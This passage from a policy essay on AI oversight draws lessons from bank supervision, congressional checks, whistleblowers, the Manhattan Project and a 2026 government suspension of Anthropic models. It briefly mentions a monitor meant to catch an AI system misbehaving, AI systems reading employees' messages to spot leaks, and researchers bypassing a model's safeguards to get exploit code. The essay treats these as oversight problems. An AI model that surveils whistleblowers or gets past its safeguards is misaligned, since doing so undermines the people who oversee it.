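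The Federal Reserve's list of 31 open findings includes such matters as how the bank developed its computer systems, managed its suppliers and checked for customers under sanctions, so the count alone doesn't show that supervisors foresaw the bank's failure and ignored it. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", though about the wrong risks. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that they had not been forceful enough. I think both are partly right, because supervisors were slow to act on the problems that caused the failure and spent much of their effort on others.

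An AI regulator could easily do the same. It might send Larkfield 31 letters about missing paperwork and only one about the monitor that is supposed to catch the system misbehaving. A legislator who heard only that the regulator was "actively engaged" would have no way to notice the imbalance.

Investors and depositors saw none of the 31 findings, but SVB's published accounts showed that its long-term bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as all its shareholders' capital. Few depositors acted on this until March. That weakens the case for publication, because the most important number was already public and most people overlooked it. They might have paid more attention to a warning from examiners than to a note in the accounts.

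The findings became public only because the bank had failed. The Federal Reserve says in its preface that it would normally have kept this material confidential but released it because the events were exceptional. *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, adds that two other agencies released confidential supervisory information on the same day. People could therefore judge the supervisors only after the bank was gone. If AI regulators followed this practice, the public would read Larkfield's file only after the accident.

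ARI might object that it copies the programme for the very largest banks, whereas the Fed supervised SVB as a regional bank for years. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) did find that the regional approach had failed to keep up with the bank's risks. But this defence is awkward for anyone designing an AI regulator, because SVB outgrew its supervisors by tripling in size in about two years, while a capability measure that doubles every four months triples in just over six months.

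### Would publishing the findings have caused a run?

Bank supervisors have a good reason for secrecy. Banks lend out most of the money that people deposit, so no bank can repay everyone at once. A depositor who reads that examiners are worried about a bank has reason to withdraw her money even if she thinks they are wrong, because other depositors may withdraw theirs first. The announcement could destroy a bank that otherwise had time to fix its problems. About 94% of SVB's deposits had no government insurance, so most of the money could have left on the first day after such an announcement.

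In May 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis, US regulators published stress test results for each of the country's 19 largest banking groups. The tests estimated how much each bank would lose in a deeper recession. Ten of the banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. No run followed, and the banks raised most of the money from private investors.

It probably mattered that regulators had tested all 19 banks in the same way and explained the method, and that the government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough. European regulators published stress tests in 2011 that inspired much less confidence. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July and needed a rescue in October. So publication can calm people even when some of the news is bad, as long as they believe the results and somebody has a plan to deal with the problems.

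The main justification for secrecy in bank supervision, that disclosure can set off a run, hardly applies to a milestone. Larkfield has no depositors, and telling the public that its system does half of the research would not change what the system can do. Investors might sell their shares, but in most cases this would not make the system more dangerous. The nearest equivalent to a run would be attackers rushing to exploit a weakness in Larkfield's monitor before the company repaired it, which is a reason to withhold the passage describing the weakness until the repair is done.

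### Who else could open the file

Even if the regulator keeps the report confidential, other people may have a right to see some of it. The table covers the United States.

| Check | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | What an agency or company hands over, often behind closed doors | Documents and testimony, normally if the majority agrees |
| Inspector general | Nearly all the records of one agency | Documents, but no change in what the agency does |
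| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agencies' records | Access to those records, through a court if necessary |
| Court | The evidence in a particular case, under seal if it is sensitive | Almost anything the law allows, once somebody sues |
| Freedom-of-information request | What is left after the exemptions | A search, and a judge's review of a refusal |
| Protected whistleblower | Whatever he or she works on | Nothing |

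Of these, only a court can order the regulator to act or stop. The others can embarrass it or tell someone with more power.

A legislative committee is most useful when its opposition members can see what the regulator has been told. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a good model. It entitles the chair or most senior opposition member of the relevant congressional committee to any information that the Commerce Department has obtained under the export rules. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power, which doesn't require majority support, to demand documents about chip exports to China (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). However, members who receive a company's confidential submission may not disclose it unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

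Under a similar clause in an AI law, at least one reader of Larkfield's file would have a motive to find fault with the regulator, but might lack the skill to do so. In 2003, after a secret briefing on government surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the programme because the rules did not let him consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but could do little else. To check an AI regulator, legislators need technical staff with the same clearance as their own.

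**Inspectors general** are watchdogs who work inside an agency and have access to almost everything in it, so they are well placed to find out whether officials ignored a report. But their reviews tend to come late. The inspector general's review of SVB came out more than six months after the bank failed, and the law required it only because the failure had cost the deposit insurance fund so much. An AI law could instead require a review every year.

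The president can also remove most inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general are therefore a weaker check on a careless agency when the president wants it to be careless.

**The Government Accountability Office (GAO)** works for Congress, so the president can't simply tell it to stop. It reported on the 2023 bank failures within weeks. But it usually sees only what an agency has collected, so it would struggle to find out what Larkfield had left out of a filing. ARI wants the GAO to review the whole scheme before the scheme expires nine years after enactment. A first review close to that date would be far too late to help with a capability that appeared in the second year.

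**Courts.** A judge can make both sides produce their evidence and can read it in private. Under ARI's plan, the government would need a court's approval to continue an emergency order. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would go further. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order it. Needing a judge's order would make it much harder to use a shutdown as a threat.

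But courts can act only if somebody brings a case. Larkfield would sue a regulator that treated it harshly. If the regulator were too lenient, both would be content, and nobody else would know enough to complain. Courts therefore protect developers from the regulator better than they protect the public from a regulator that a developer has captured.

Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request, but the exemptions cover most of the relevant records. One exemption protects bank examiners' reports. Another protects companies' confidential commercial information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. California has exempted Larkfield's internal-risk summaries from the state's public-records law. Nobody would think to request a report about a milestone they had never heard of, either.

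### Why people might not believe a whistleblower

The remaining check is an employee who speaks up. An engineer at Larkfield may know that the regulator received a misleading report, or that officials received an accurate one and did nothing. SB 53 protects certain employees who take serious concerns to the authorities or to managers. It doesn't offer the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper, as the engineer may want to do if the authorities are at fault.

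Suppose she posts anyway that Larkfield's AI now does half of the company's research. Many readers would dismiss her claim, because people in the industry make excited claims about AI every week, some of them to attract investors. Readers also have no earlier figure to compare hers with. Larkfield could truthfully reply that it has always used AI tools. A cynical company might even welcome frequent false rumours, because they would make a true one less believable.

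She would probably need documents to convince people, such as records of the system doing research by itself or a long series of internal messages. Taking them could expose her to a lawsuit. If Larkfield had kept its teams from sharing information with each other, she might have only part of the evidence.

A public baseline would make her job much easier. If Larkfield had published a figure of 20% in December, along with its rule for counting, she could say that the figure had reached 50% under the same rule. Journalists would know what to ask, and other employees could confirm or correct her without explaining the whole project. Regularly publishing even a rough number therefore protects the public by informing them and by making a cover-up harder.

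Whistleblowers also become a weaker check as the milestone approaches. A company that has automated most of its research needs fewer researchers, so fewer people might object. AI systems could read the remaining employees' messages for signs of a leak. Laws to protect whistleblowers are still worth having, but governments may be less able to rely on them as AI takes over more of the research.

### When the president wants the secret kept

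In the essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects companies to protect themselves from whistleblowers by telling the president early. If a company hid its progress from the White House, an employee could reveal it at any time, and an alarmed president could shut the project down. He therefore expects the company's leaders to go to the president first, describe the technology as powerful and dangerous, and ask for help keeping it from China. This would make the president "a fellow conspirator", in Kokotajlo's words, and make a later whistleblower look like a traitor.

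The president would have trouble noticing if the company was wrong about safety, because he lacks the technical knowledge to judge a safety case and every expert he consults might leak. Kokotajlo also doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project against the president's wishes.

If he is right, several of the checks in the table would fail together. CAISI, the rest of the Commerce Department and most inspectors general ultimately answer to the president, so a report that stays within the executive branch in effect has only one reader. Sending a copy to someone the president can't dismiss would be safer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would do this by giving the quarterly summaries to state attorneys general who ask for them, though the summaries may not contain much.

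Kokotajlo cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He says its leaders hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and the historical record largely supports this. The project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress who voted for the money didn't know what it was for. In 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed a handful of congressional leaders, who helped get the funds approved without a debate. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing detailed information about the bomb to Soviet intelligence.

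As a senator in 1943, Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in military spending. When he began to ask about the Manhattan Project's factories, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet intelligence had known about the project for years.

In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. They sent it through official channels, and it never reached him. Because they could not publish it, officials who disagreed with them controlled whether anyone read it.

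I think the comparison has limits. The country was at war, and the project's secrecy did work against Germany and Japan. The most damaging Soviet thefts were of methods, which few people want AI companies to publish. The government was also building the bomb itself, so there was no regulator for a developer to capture. The case supports the narrower claim that secrecy can hide a project from a country's own legislature more effectively than from a determined rival.

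### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Presidents don't always side with developers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), written by a former government lawyer for Just Security, discusses the export controls, which the publication described as "unprecedented".

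The public heard several explanations, and little of the evidence behind them:

- Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of this.
- Bloomberg obtained the letter and reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. His department declined to comment.
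- Reuters also obtained the letter. It reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns, as Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported for Fox Business.

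The two accounts of the letter are compatible, because Lutnick could name a general danger without explaining why these models posed it. Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. It said that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

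If that is accurate, the government suspended two commercial models over something that competing products could also do. A suspicious observer could also point to a motive, since earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

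But almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to play down the problem. Officials may have known of something worse, or may have reasonably decided to stop the models first and investigate afterwards. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe this difficulty in Plan A, part of their AI 2040 scenario. Anyone who can't see the evidence, whether a voter or a judge, can't tell a corrupt regulator that punishes companies it dislikes from a fair one whose targets call it corrupt.

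Publishing the Amazon report would have been a fairly simple way to help outsiders decide. Anthropic says its new safeguards block the report's technique more than 99% of the time, so once they were in place, the government or Amazon could have published the report with little risk. Independent researchers could then have tried the technique on other models to check Anthropic's claim that its models were nothing special.

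A court might also have examined the evidence, and Anthropic had grounds for a challenge. Export-control experts told Reuters that the export rules don't normally cover remote use, which is how customers use AI models. However, Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had a harder case than most companies. It chose to comply and negotiate. Lutnick ended the controls with a second letter, in which he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

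Members of Congress knew little more than the public. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy for restricting advanced models, which they called a "black-box" process. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Because they were in the minority, they could not compel the administration to answer.

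The public learned as much as it did because the government's action hurt Anthropic and Anthropic objected. If officials had received an alarming report about Fable 5 and agreed with the company to do nothing, neither side would have written a blog post. Companies will usually object publicly when a regulator is too harsh, but the public may not find out when it is too lenient.

### The Medicare portal

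Sometimes the government has its own reasons to prefer silence. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government about an incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, before the public knew about it.

It was sensible to tell the government first. As with other software flaws, officials may need time to find out what happened and fix any security gap before attackers hear of it. But Medicare is a public scheme, so the ministers who could decide when to tell people might also have to answer for any weakness in it. That gives them a reason to delay even without regulatory capture. A company has the same conflict of interest when it decides whether to announce its own accident.

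None of this means that anyone misused the interval, but citizens can now ask about it because they know when the government found out. A law on confidential reporting could make this routine by requiring the regulator to list the date and general subject of each report in a public log within, say, 30 days. If Larkfield reported its milestone on 10 March, the log might show only that a developer filed a report on research automation that day. Rivals would learn a little from this, but a legislator could ask in June what the regulator had done since March, and an engineer who thought the answer was false would know there was a report on file that could disprove it.
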